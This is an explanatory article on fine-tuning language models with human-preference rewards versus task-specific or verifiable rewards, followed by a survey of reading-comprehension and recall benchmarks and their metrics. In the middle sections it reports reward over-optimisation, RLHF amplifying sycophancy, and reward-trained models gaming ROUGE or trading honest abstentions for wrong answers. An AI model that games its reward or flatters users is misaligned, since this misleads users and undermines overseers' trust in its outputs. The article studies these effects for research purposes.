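# Fine-tuning language models on human preference data versus task-specific reward

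## What are the two kinds of reward, and how does each change a model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It gets most of its abilities from *pretraining*, in which developers train it to make that prediction across an enormous collection of text. A pretrained model has learned grammar, facts, misconceptions and all styles of writing, good and bad, and it can continue a prompt in any of them. Developers then *fine-tune* it by training it further, on far less data, to give the kind of response they want. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why pretraining is not enough. A model ought to know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but developers don't want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers.

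The simplest kind of fine-tuning is *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model by imitation. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model learns to predict those responses token by token, much as it did in pretraining. This works well up to a point, but Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the imitation objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as a made-up fact, from trivial ones, such as a poorly chosen synonym. It also pushes the model to copy poor demonstrations along with good ones.

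In *reinforcement learning*, the language model writes its own responses to a prompt instead of learning from demonstrations. Researchers call the model the *policy* in this setting. Mathematically, a policy is a probability distribution over the possible responses to each prompt. Each response gets a number, the *reward*, and training adjusts the policy to make responses with high rewards more probable. Most of the difference between a model tuned to please people in general chat and a model tuned to do well on one task comes from how developers produce the reward.

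### Breadth and source

Rewards used in fine-tuning differ in two independent ways: how broadly they apply and where the score comes from. A reward can apply to anything a user might type or only to one defined task, such as answering questions about a passage. Its score can come from human judgement or from an automatic check. Examples exist of all four combinations. Discussions of fine-tuning often treat "human preference" and "task-specific reward" as opposites, but the first term describes the source of the score and the second describes how broadly the reward applies.

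Most people use RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to mean training with a broad reward based on human judgement. Raters see two responses to the same prompt, on any subject, and pick one, which produces a *preference pair*. Developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict the picks, and then train the language model, or policy, against the reward model's scores. A reward model trained on choices across open-ended chat is called a *general preference reward*. One source of pairs is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost. That request has no answer key, so the score has to reflect clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness together.

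Human preference data can also be limited to a single task. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had labellers compare only summaries of Reddit posts, and released 64,832 of these comparisons. To keep quality high, they gave labellers detailed instructions and a shared chat room for questions. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The team used the comparisons to train a *task-specific reward model*, then trained a policy of 1.3 billion parameters against it. Labellers preferred this policy's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate the references.

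Reading comprehension is well suited to a narrow reward from an automatic check. In *DCN+*, Xiong, Zhong and Socher (2017) trained a model on SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are stretches of text in an accompanying passage. Their reward was token F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the *gold answer*, the one recorded in the dataset as correct. Mathematics problems suit this approach even better. Lambert gives the example of summing all primes below 20. A short program takes the last number in the response, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 if they match. A score like this is now called a *verifiable reward*, and training against one is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The inventors of the name first planned to use "ground truth" instead of "verifiable", but a checking function can also pass code or a formatted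 reply that has many correct versions and no single true answer on file.

The remaining combination is a broad automatic check. A program can't grade an open-ended conversation, but it can check certain features of a response on any subject. *Tulu 3* (2024), a project of the Allen Institute for AI, rewarded responses for obeying constraints in the prompt that code can verify, whatever the prompt was about. *ReSyn* (2026) gets its breadth from a large collection of synthetic environments, each with its own verifier that returns 1 or 0. These checks are broad but shallow, since a reply can satisfy every formatting rule in the prompt and still be useless.

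The phrase "task-specific reward" can mean either a learned model of what labellers think of summaries or a word count against a gold answer. The learned model misses whatever the labellers miss, while a verifiable reward, which a program computes, misses whatever that program does not test.

Some rewards don't fit neatly into either kind. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, divides verifiable rewards into those that compare an output with a gold answer, run generated code, or check constraints such as format, but adds that where no gold answer exists, developers sometimes have another language model judge correctness during training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used a learned reward model whose training labels came from a rule that checked final answers. The same training algorithm can also be used with either kind of reward, so it doesn't identify which kind a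 model had. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, now the usual algorithm for verifiable rewards, and used it with that learned reward model. *Tulu 3* used verifiable rewards with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the older algorithm that Stiennon and colleagues had used for human preferences.

### From a rater's choice to a score

A choice between two responses isn't a number, so developers need a rule to turn one into the other. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some underlying score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

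$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "wins against", and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. A 1-point lead raises the higher scorer's chance to 73%, and a 2-point lead raises it to 88%.

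The reward model itself is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer on top that outputs one number. Training sets its parameters, written $\phi$, so as to make the choices on record as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the dataset of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the response the rater chose, $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. A pair adds only 0.13 to the loss when the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, but 2.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points below. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the reward model currently ranks incorrectly.

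The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every response's score changes nothing, and a preference reward has no natural zero. (Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.) A bigger problem is that a preference pair records which response raters preferred but not why. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, the reward rises with length as well as accuracy, and the loss cannot separate the two.

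Stiennon and colleagues found a bias toward longer summaries in their own reward model. They had labellers make small edits that improved a summary. When such an edit also made the summary shorter, the larger reward model scored the better version higher only 62.6% of the time, whereas human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. The model was still good by most standards. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original above the altered version in 97.2% of cases.

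A verifiable reward requires no reward model and no Bradley–Terry loss. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, describes RLVR as RLHF with the human comparisons replaced by a deterministic function of the prompt and the response. The function usually returns 0 or 1, though it can return grades in between, as token F1 does.

### Reward minus a penalty

Pushing the average reward as high as possible eventually makes a model worse, whichever kind of reward is used. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, optimising some more heavily than others, and asked labellers to compare the output with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with heavier optimisation the labellers' verdicts fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, until its scores were negatively correlated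 with human preference. The same thing happened with ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. With verifiable rewards, average benchmark scores in the *Tulu 3* experiments also dropped sharply once a policy had moved far from its starting point.

The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving. Call the model as it stood before reinforcement learning the *base model*, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and the policy in training $\pi$. (In most pipelines this base has already had supervised fine-tuning.) For each prompt, training then looks for the policy that maximises

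$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the policy equals the base model and grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the base model seldom gave. A large $\beta$ weakens this penalty relative to the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write the objective this way in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Rafailov and colleagues, like many others, use $\beta$ for the weight on the penalty itself, so their $\beta$ is the reciprocal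 of this one. This difference often confuses people reading across papers.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model learned to score. The second reason matters much less when the reward is an exact check of the answer.

The maximisation has an exact solution:

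$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

The new probability of each response is the base model's probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, then divided by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. An extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against any other response by $e^{\beta}$, about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1. A response that the base model never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

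On this view, reinforcement learning changes how often a model does things it can already do. Some evidence in *DeepSeekMath* fits this view well. After reinforcement learning, the most common of many sampled answers was right more often, but the chance that at least one sample was right didn't improve, so training made correct answers more frequent where the model could already produce them.

The formula is an idealisation, because real training takes a finite number of noisy steps on a network's weights. Shapira and colleagues say only that algorithms such as PPO approximate the solution when they run close to convergence on a flexible enough network. Some recent recipes, including the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), leave out the KL penalty. The formula doesn't describe those recipes, which keep the policy near its starting point mainly by limiting how much each update can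 change it.

### Which behaviours become more common

The solution gives a direct answer to a practical question: if developers train on a given reward, what else about the responses will change? Let $g(x,y)$ measure any feature of a response. It might be 1 if the response runs past 200 words and 0 otherwise, or 1 if the response agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[g(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[g(x,y)]=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g(x,y),\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big)$$

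The left side is the change in the feature's frequency (or average level) from before training to after. The covariance on the right is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Since $Z(x)$ is always positive, the sign of the covariance determines the direction of the change. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when its covariance with $e^{\beta r}$ is positive among the base model's own responses. This can happen just because the behaviour appears in the same responses as something that scores well, even if it doesn't cause the high score and nobody intended to reward it.

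Training makes a yes-or-no behaviour more common if $e^{\beta r}$ has a higher average over the base model's responses that show the behaviour than over those that don't, and rarer if the average is lower. The size of the change also depends on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the base model's responses that show the behaviour, so training tends to change behaviours that the base model shows about half the time more than those it nearly always or nearly never shows. When training is gentle (small $\beta$), comparing average rewards gives the same answer. When training is hard (large $\beta$), a few responses with extreme rewards can dominate the exponential average, and Shapira and colleagues show that a behaviour that gentle training makes rarer may then become more common.

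All of this holds whatever the source of the reward, but the source affects how to interpret an unwelcome covariance between the reward and a behaviour. Shapira and colleagues argue that a systematic tilt towards some behaviour in a preference reward reflects the people who supplied the comparisons. If a check is supposed to track correctness, they regard a tilt towards agreeing with the user as a mistake in the specification. That seems right for the reward itself, but a check with no mistake in it can still shift other behaviours, as a small example shows.

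### A worked example

Suppose a model answering a question about a passage can give a terse correct answer, a polished correct answer, a polished wrong answer, or an *abstention*, such as replying that the passage doesn't contain the answer. The numbers below are invented. The preference rewards represent raters who like polish a great deal, like correctness somewhat, and dislike abstentions. The correctness rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In both cases $\beta$ is 1.

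| Response | Base probability | Preference reward | Probability after | Correctness reward | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse, correct | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Polished, correct | 0.20 | 2 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Polished, wrong | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Abstention | 0.20 | −1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.11 |

For the preference reward, multiplying each base probability by $e^{r}$ gives 0.30, 1.48, 1.34 and 0.07. These add up to about 3.20, and dividing each by that total gives the first "after" column. For the correctness reward, the products are 0.82, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.20, with a total of about 1.86.

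Training on the invented raters' preferences raises the share of wrong answers from 0.30 to 0.42, even though the raters score the polished correct answer highest. It leads the polished wrong answer by half a point, so by the Bradley–Terry formula they choose it over the wrong one 62% of the time. By the covariance test, the share of wrong answers rises because the average of $e^{r}$ is 4.48 for the polished wrong answer and 2.64 across the other responses. The second average is lower because it includes terse answers and abstentions, which the raters mark down and which lose probability to the polished wrong answer.

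The preference reward raises the model's overall chance of answering correctly from 0.50 to 0.56. But among the cases where the model gives an answer, the share that is correct falls from 62.5% to 57%, because the model now almost never abstains and wrong answers have replaced many of the abstentions. Reporting only one of these figures would be misleading.

Under the correctness reward, the chance of a right answer rises to 0.73 and the chance of a wrong answer falls to 0.16. Responses that earn the same reward keep their relative proportions. The ratio of terse to polished correct answers stays at 3 to 2 because the check scores them alike. The ratio of wrong answers to abstentions also stays at 3 to 2, so the model loses nearly half of its honest "the passage doesn't say" responses along with nearly half of its errors. The share of polished responses falls from 0.50 to 0.45, even though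 the reward doesn't depend on polish, because the base model's polished answers were wrong more often than its other responses.

The two reward scales are not comparable, so the table doesn't show which reward moves a model further. The units of a preference score come from the odds of a rater's choice, while the 1 point for a correct answer is a convention. If the designer had awarded 3 points instead, correct answers would have ended up with 0.95 of the probability, not 0.73.

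Tripling the rewards has the same effect as tripling $\beta$. In the preference column, it moves the polished correct answer to 0.75 and the polished wrong one to 0.25, below where it began. The share of wrong answers therefore rises at first and later falls as $\beta$ increases. It falls only because these raters scored the correct version slightly higher. If they had scored the wrong one slightly higher, increasing $\beta$ further would have moved nearly all the probability to it.

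### DPO and GRPO

Two algorithms account for much of how developers now carry out this kind of training. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, comes from Rafailov and colleagues, and it starts from the observation that the exact solution can run backwards. Given a policy, one can solve for the reward that would have produced it, which is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put that into the Bradley–Terry loss and the extra term cancels, because both responses in a pair share a prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

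$$\text{DPO loss}=\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\,h(x,y_l)-h(x,y_w)}\big)\Big],\qquad h(x,y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $h$ is the reward worked out from the policy, without the term that cancels. The loss has the same form as the reward model's, because $-\log\sigma(t)$ equals $\log(1+e^{-t})$.

Each DPO update makes the winner more probable and the loser less so, with most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO uses no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate anything during training. It has the same target as RLHF, so the covariance identity applies to it in the ideal case too. The pairs don't have to come from people. In the *DeepSeekMath* comparisons of training methods, a rule sorted the pairs for DPO by whether the answer was correct.

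GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, addresses a different nuisance. PPO needs a *value model*, often as big as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect, so that training can tell whether a given response did better or worse than expected. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses the group as its own yardstick. The *advantage* of response $i$, meaning how strongly training should encourage or discourage it, is

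$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation, the typical spread of rewards within the group. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it, the update compares several answers to one question, which is why GRPO often runs with many more samples per prompt than PPO. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Training then raises the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative. A clipping rule stops rewarding further movement once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion.

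*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) states the version now common in RLVR, in which $r_i$ is 1 if the response is equivalent to the gold answer and 0 otherwise. Mroueh works out what the advantage becomes in that case. If $p$ is the share of correct responses in the group, then

$$A_i=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\ \text{ if correct},\qquad A_i=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\ \text{ if not.}$$

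If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If six are correct, each success gets 0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. Training therefore mostly reinforces the rare successes on hard questions and mostly punishes the rare mistakes on easy ones. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the question contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Abstentions count as failures, so they are penalized more heavily on easy questions than on hard ones.

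Dividing by the standard deviation also makes GRPO push harder than the plain objective does. In the worked example, half of the base model's responses are correct, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the gap between right and wrong grows from 1 point to 2. Mroueh proves that over repeated rounds the success rate settles above the base model's, assuming that there is no clipping and that each round reaches its exact optimum. For the invented numbers with $\beta$ at 1, the formula gives a chance of a correct answer that rises from 0.50 to 0.88 after one round, then to 0.96 and 0.99. The ratio of terse to polished versions would still be 3 to 2.

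### From word overlap to human choices, and back to checks

Training on a task's own score predates chatbots. In 2017, reading comprehension models usually learned to predict where in the passage the gold answer starts and ends. Xiong and colleagues objected that this penalised a nearly right answer as heavily as a nonsensical one. For example, if the gold answer was a phrase naming the Golden State Warriors team of 2017, "Warriors" scored no better than "history". Adding F1 as a reward helped modestly. Without the combined objective, their model lost 0.7 points of exact match (the share of answers identical to the gold answer) and 1.0 point of F1, and learning from the reward was extremely hard unless the model also trained on the old objective. That same year, *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) applied a similar method to news summaries,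 using a variant of ROUGE as the reward. The model trained on the reward alone reached a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16, against 38.30 for ordinary supervised training, but human evaluators rated its readability at only 4.18 out of 10, against 6.76. Its summaries tended to end in fragments. A mixture of the two objectives got the highest readability rating, 7.04, and still beat supervised training on ROUGE. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) offers the plausible explanation that the reward-trained model may gain ROUGE by giving up what it had learned about fluent language.

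Human ratings offered an alternative to automatic metrics such as ROUGE. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) found that ROUGE could hardly pick out the summaries people liked, and that training with a reward learned from human ratings of 2,500 summaries led to better-rated output. Stiennon and colleagues compared the two by generating many summaries of each post and keeping the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or their reward model. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping sooner, and at a substantially lower level of quality. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the policy trained on human feedback. On that second group, the reward model agreed with labellers 62% of the time. For some years, these results seemed to favour learned rewards. Automatic checks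 returned in late 2024 for tasks where a program can test the answer itself rather than its resemblance to a reference text. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek-R1 were the first models to succeed with this approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the rest of the industry soon followed. Lambert's table of notable reasoning-model reports from 2025 has 26 entries. These models still go through a lot of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) too.

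## How is skill at reading and answering questions measured?

The choice of test can decide which reward appears to make a model better at reading and answering questions. Each test sets what the model sees before it answers and what form the answer takes. A program, another model or a person then marks the answer, and each kind of marker makes different mistakes.

### The main tests

SQuAD, the dataset that Xiong and colleagues used, has about 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answers are all *spans* of the paragraph, which makes marking easy, but a model can often find the right span just by locating the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Every question also had an answer, so the dataset didn't test whether models could recognize when the paragraph didn't contain one. SQuAD 2.0 (2018) added about 50,000 questions that look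 answerable but aren't, which a model should decline to answer. They make up about half of the development set, which researchers normally use for testing, so a program that never answers scores about 50% there.

DROP (2019) has about 96,000 questions that mostly require some arithmetic, counting or sorting. A typical passage describes an American football game, and the question might be how many yards longer one field goal was than another. The answer often doesn't appear in the passage, so a model can't always find it by matching words. But a model can also read the passage correctly and still fail the question because it subtracts badly.

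QuALITY tests reading on longer passages, which average about 5,000 tokens, and gives four possible answers to each question. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that three to five people, working without a time limit, determined the correct choice for each question. Multiple choice suits questions such as those about a character's motives, where nobody could list every acceptable wording of the answer. But a model can also get the right answer by guessing or by ruling out implausible options. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which tests factual knowledge in several formats, treats recognising a correct answer as a different form of knowledge from producing one.

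Other tests measure recall by giving the model no passage. TriviaQA consists of questions by trivia enthusiasts, and Natural Questions consists of real Google searches. Both came with documents, but researchers often withhold them to test what a model remembers. OpenAI built SimpleQA (2024) specifically to test recall, with 4,326 questions on obscure facts. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong answers in its answer key and many repetitive questions, including 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut it to 1,000 questions. Models with a search tool get nearly all of these right, so the test measures memory only when the tool is off.

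FACTS Grounding measures *faithfulness*, or whether a response sticks to a document that the user supplies. The documents run to 32,000 tokens, the requests call for long answers, and the instructions forbid outside knowledge. There is no gold answer. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. A vague response could pass that check, so a second check disqualifies responses that don't properly address the request. In one example, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told only that the company faced challenges. A faithful summary can still be false, because it will repeat any errors in the document.

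Recall and faithfulness don't necessarily improve together. Cheng and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on recall (76.4% to 63.2%) but lower on grounding (69.0% to 74.2%). Claude 4.5 Opus scored 16 points higher than GPT-4.1 on grounding but 21 points lower on recall. Studies that report "better question answering" after training have usually measured only one of these abilities.

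### Exact match and token F1

SQuAD and DROP normally use two automatic scores that compare the response with the gold answer as strings. The standard SQuAD script first lowercases both strings and removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". *Exact match* is 1 if the cleaned strings are identical and 0 otherwise.

*Token F1* gives credit for shared words. Precision, $P$, is the share of the response's words that are also in the gold answer. Recall, $R$, is the share of the gold answer's words that are also in the response. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either one is low:

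$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a question has several gold answers, the response gets its highest score against any of them. The test score is the average over all questions.

Suppose the gold answer is "Treaty of Paris". The table shows four possible responses.

| Response | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Paris | 1 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1 |
| It was signed as Treaty of Paris in 1783 | 0 | 3/9 | 3/3 | 0.5 |
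| No, it was not the Treaty of Paris | 0 | 3/7 | 3/3 | 0.6 |
| Treaty of Versailles | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

The full sentence is correct, and it gets the lowest F1 of the four. A flat denial of the right answer beats it, and so does the wrong treaty. String scores can therefore mark down a chatty model that knows the answer. This is a serious problem for comparing the two kinds of reward, because training on general preferences tends to produce full sentences, while training on F1 itself produces bare phrases. (InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model trained on human preferences, lost ground on SQuAD and DROP, and string scoring may account for some of that.)

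Correct abstentions can also be marked wrong. The gold answer to an unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 question is an empty string, so a model that replies "The passage doesn't say" gets 0 unless someone converts the reply to an empty string first. DROP's version of F1 fixes one fault in standard F1 by giving no credit for matching words when the numbers don't match.

A partial remedy is to tell the model to reply with only the answer, though the test then also measures how well the model follows that instruction. Another is to check only whether the response contains the gold answer, but this would accept the denial in the table as well as the correct sentence.

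### Grading by another model

Researchers now usually have a second language model grade the answers. For SimpleQA Verified, the grader gets the question, the gold answer and the response, and labels the response correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grader is told to ignore wording and any extra detail that doesn't contradict the gold answer, so the sentence about the Treaty of Paris would pass. A response can mention several candidates as long as it commits to one. Otherwise it counts as not attempted, which stops a model from scoring by listing every name that might be right.

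Graders make mistakes too. Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA grader mark each response ten times with its randomness turned up, then read the responses whose marks varied most. Approximate numbers were one cause of inconsistent marks. For example, the gold answer to a question about UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, and the grader marked 8,333 as incorrect. The researchers rewrote such gold answers to include an acceptable range, in this case 8,199 to 8,365. That change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. Soft refusals, such as a reply that a TV show never gives the exact figure, also got inconsistent marks.

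Graders make many more errors in FACTS Grounding, where they check a long response against a long document, than when they compare a response with a short gold answer. Cheng and colleagues tested their graders on 320 responses that people had already rated, about 79% of them as grounded. The two graders they chose, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, agreed with the human ratings 76% and 72% of the time. A grader that passed every response would have agreed about 79% of the time but caught no unsupported claims. Cheng and colleagues therefore had good reason not to choose by raw agreement, and they used a score that gives equal weight to how well a grader identifies grounded and ungrounded responses.

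The published precision and recall figures imply how many errors each model made in judging 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the ungrounded responses, just over half, and rejected 42 of the grounded ones. GPT-5 was stricter, passing 22 of the ungrounded responses and rejecting 69 of the grounded ones. If those error rates held on the leaderboard, a model that never made an unsupported claim would average only about 78%, so the top score of 74.2% could be closer to the highest achievable score than it appears. The rates probably don't carry over exactly, since different models make different errors. Still, the margin of about 2 points that Cheng and colleagues attach to each score can't account for all the uncertainty.

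Graders may also favour responses from their own model family, so FACTS Grounding averages scores from two graders from different companies. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses three graders on a benchmark of legal work. It checked them for this bias and found little.

### Scores that count abstentions

Plain accuracy gives no credit for either an abstention or a wrong answer, even though a wrong answer is usually worse for a user than no answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four of the most widely used benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) are scored this way, so a model loses no points by guessing.

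Several scores try to reflect this. One is accuracy on attempted questions only. SimpleQA's main score is the harmonic mean of that figure and overall accuracy. Its name is also "F1", but it has nothing to do with shared words. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, subtract a point for each wrong answer. Their benchmark tests recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and its main score is the Omniscience Index:

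$$\mathrm{OI}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

Here $c$ is the number of correct answers, $i$ the number of incorrect ones, $p$ the number of partially correct ones and $a$ the number of abstentions. The index runs from −100 to 100. They also report a *hallucination rate*, $i/(p+i+a)$, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right.

The table applies these scores to three invented models that each face 100 questions.

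| Right / wrong / abstained | Accuracy | Accuracy on attempts | SimpleQA F1 | Omniscience Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 50% | 50% | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 40 / 10 / 50 | 40% | 80% | 53 | 30 | 17% |
| 5 / 0 / 95 | 5% | 100% | 10 | 5 | 0% |

The model that always answers wins on accuracy, the one that abstains half the time wins on SimpleQA F1 and the index, and the one that hardly ever answers wins on the other two. The ranking of real models also depends on the metric. In the recall test of Cheng and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-5 on accuracy, 57.0% to 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, and GPT-5 got 64.3% of the questions it attempted right, compared with 58.2% for o3.

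Under the Omniscience Index, a model with probability $q$ of being right expects to gain $q-(1-q)$ by answering, which is positive only when $q$ is above one half. If a wrong answer lost $k$ points instead of 1, the break-even probability would be $k/(1+k)$, or 75% for a penalty of 3. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which varies by use. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of the index: a model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models in their first round of results.

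To measure whether a model abstains on the right questions, a test needs both questions the model should answer and questions it shouldn't, as in *Know2Guess* (2026). In that test, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, abstained every time it should have, but also on 36% of the questions it should have answered. Qwen3.5-9B abstained on 92% of the questions that called for it and on fewer than 6% of the others.

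The prompt also has a large effect. In the AA-Omniscience prompt, Jackson and colleagues tell models to answer only if they are confident. The research group Epoch AI used to ask only the bare question. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 then declined 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so a ranking by accuracy mostly reflected willingness to guess. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction to give a single best guess. Abstentions among the models it retested fell from an average of 15% to under 1%, and it retired the older scores. Both prompts are sensible, but Epoch AI's measures how much a model can recall when pushed, while the AA-Omniscience prompt measures what a user gets after asking for caution.

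### Calibration

Abstention is a crude signal of uncertainty, since the model either answers or doesn't. If the model also gives a probability that its answer is correct, researchers can measure its *calibration*, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

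$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(q_j-o_j)^2$$

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) puts answers with similar confidence into bins. In each bin $B$ it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and then it averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{B}\frac{|B|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B)-\text{confidence}(B)\big|$$

A model might answer ten questions, giving 90% confidence on five and getting four right, then giving 60% confidence on the other five and getting two right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.1 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. Each group holds half the questions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer adds 0.01 at 90% confidence and 0.16 at 60%, and each wrong answer adds 0.81 and 0.36 respectively. The total is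 2.25, which divided by ten questions gives a score of 0.225.

A second model that also gets six of the ten right but gives 60% confidence every time has an ECE of 0, which is perfect, and a Brier score of 0.24, which is slightly worse than the first model's. Its confidence never varies, so it doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust. The first model is overconfident, but its 90% answers are right more often than its 60% answers. ECE measures only whether confidence matches accuracy on average, while the Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so it's worth reporting both. ECE also changes with the choice of bins, which makes figures from different papers hard to compare.

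If a model assigns 100% confidence to every answer, its Brier score and ECE both equal its error rate, so they provide no information beyond its accuracy.

### Where scores stand in 2026

A test is *saturated* when the best models all score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. The remaining "errors" are often faults in the answer key. Most of the classic reading tests are saturated or nearly so.

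| Test | Standing |
|---|---|
| SQuAD | Models passed the human reference score in 2018 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Models passed the human reference score in 2019 |
| DROP | About 90 F1 by late 2024, against about 96 for people |
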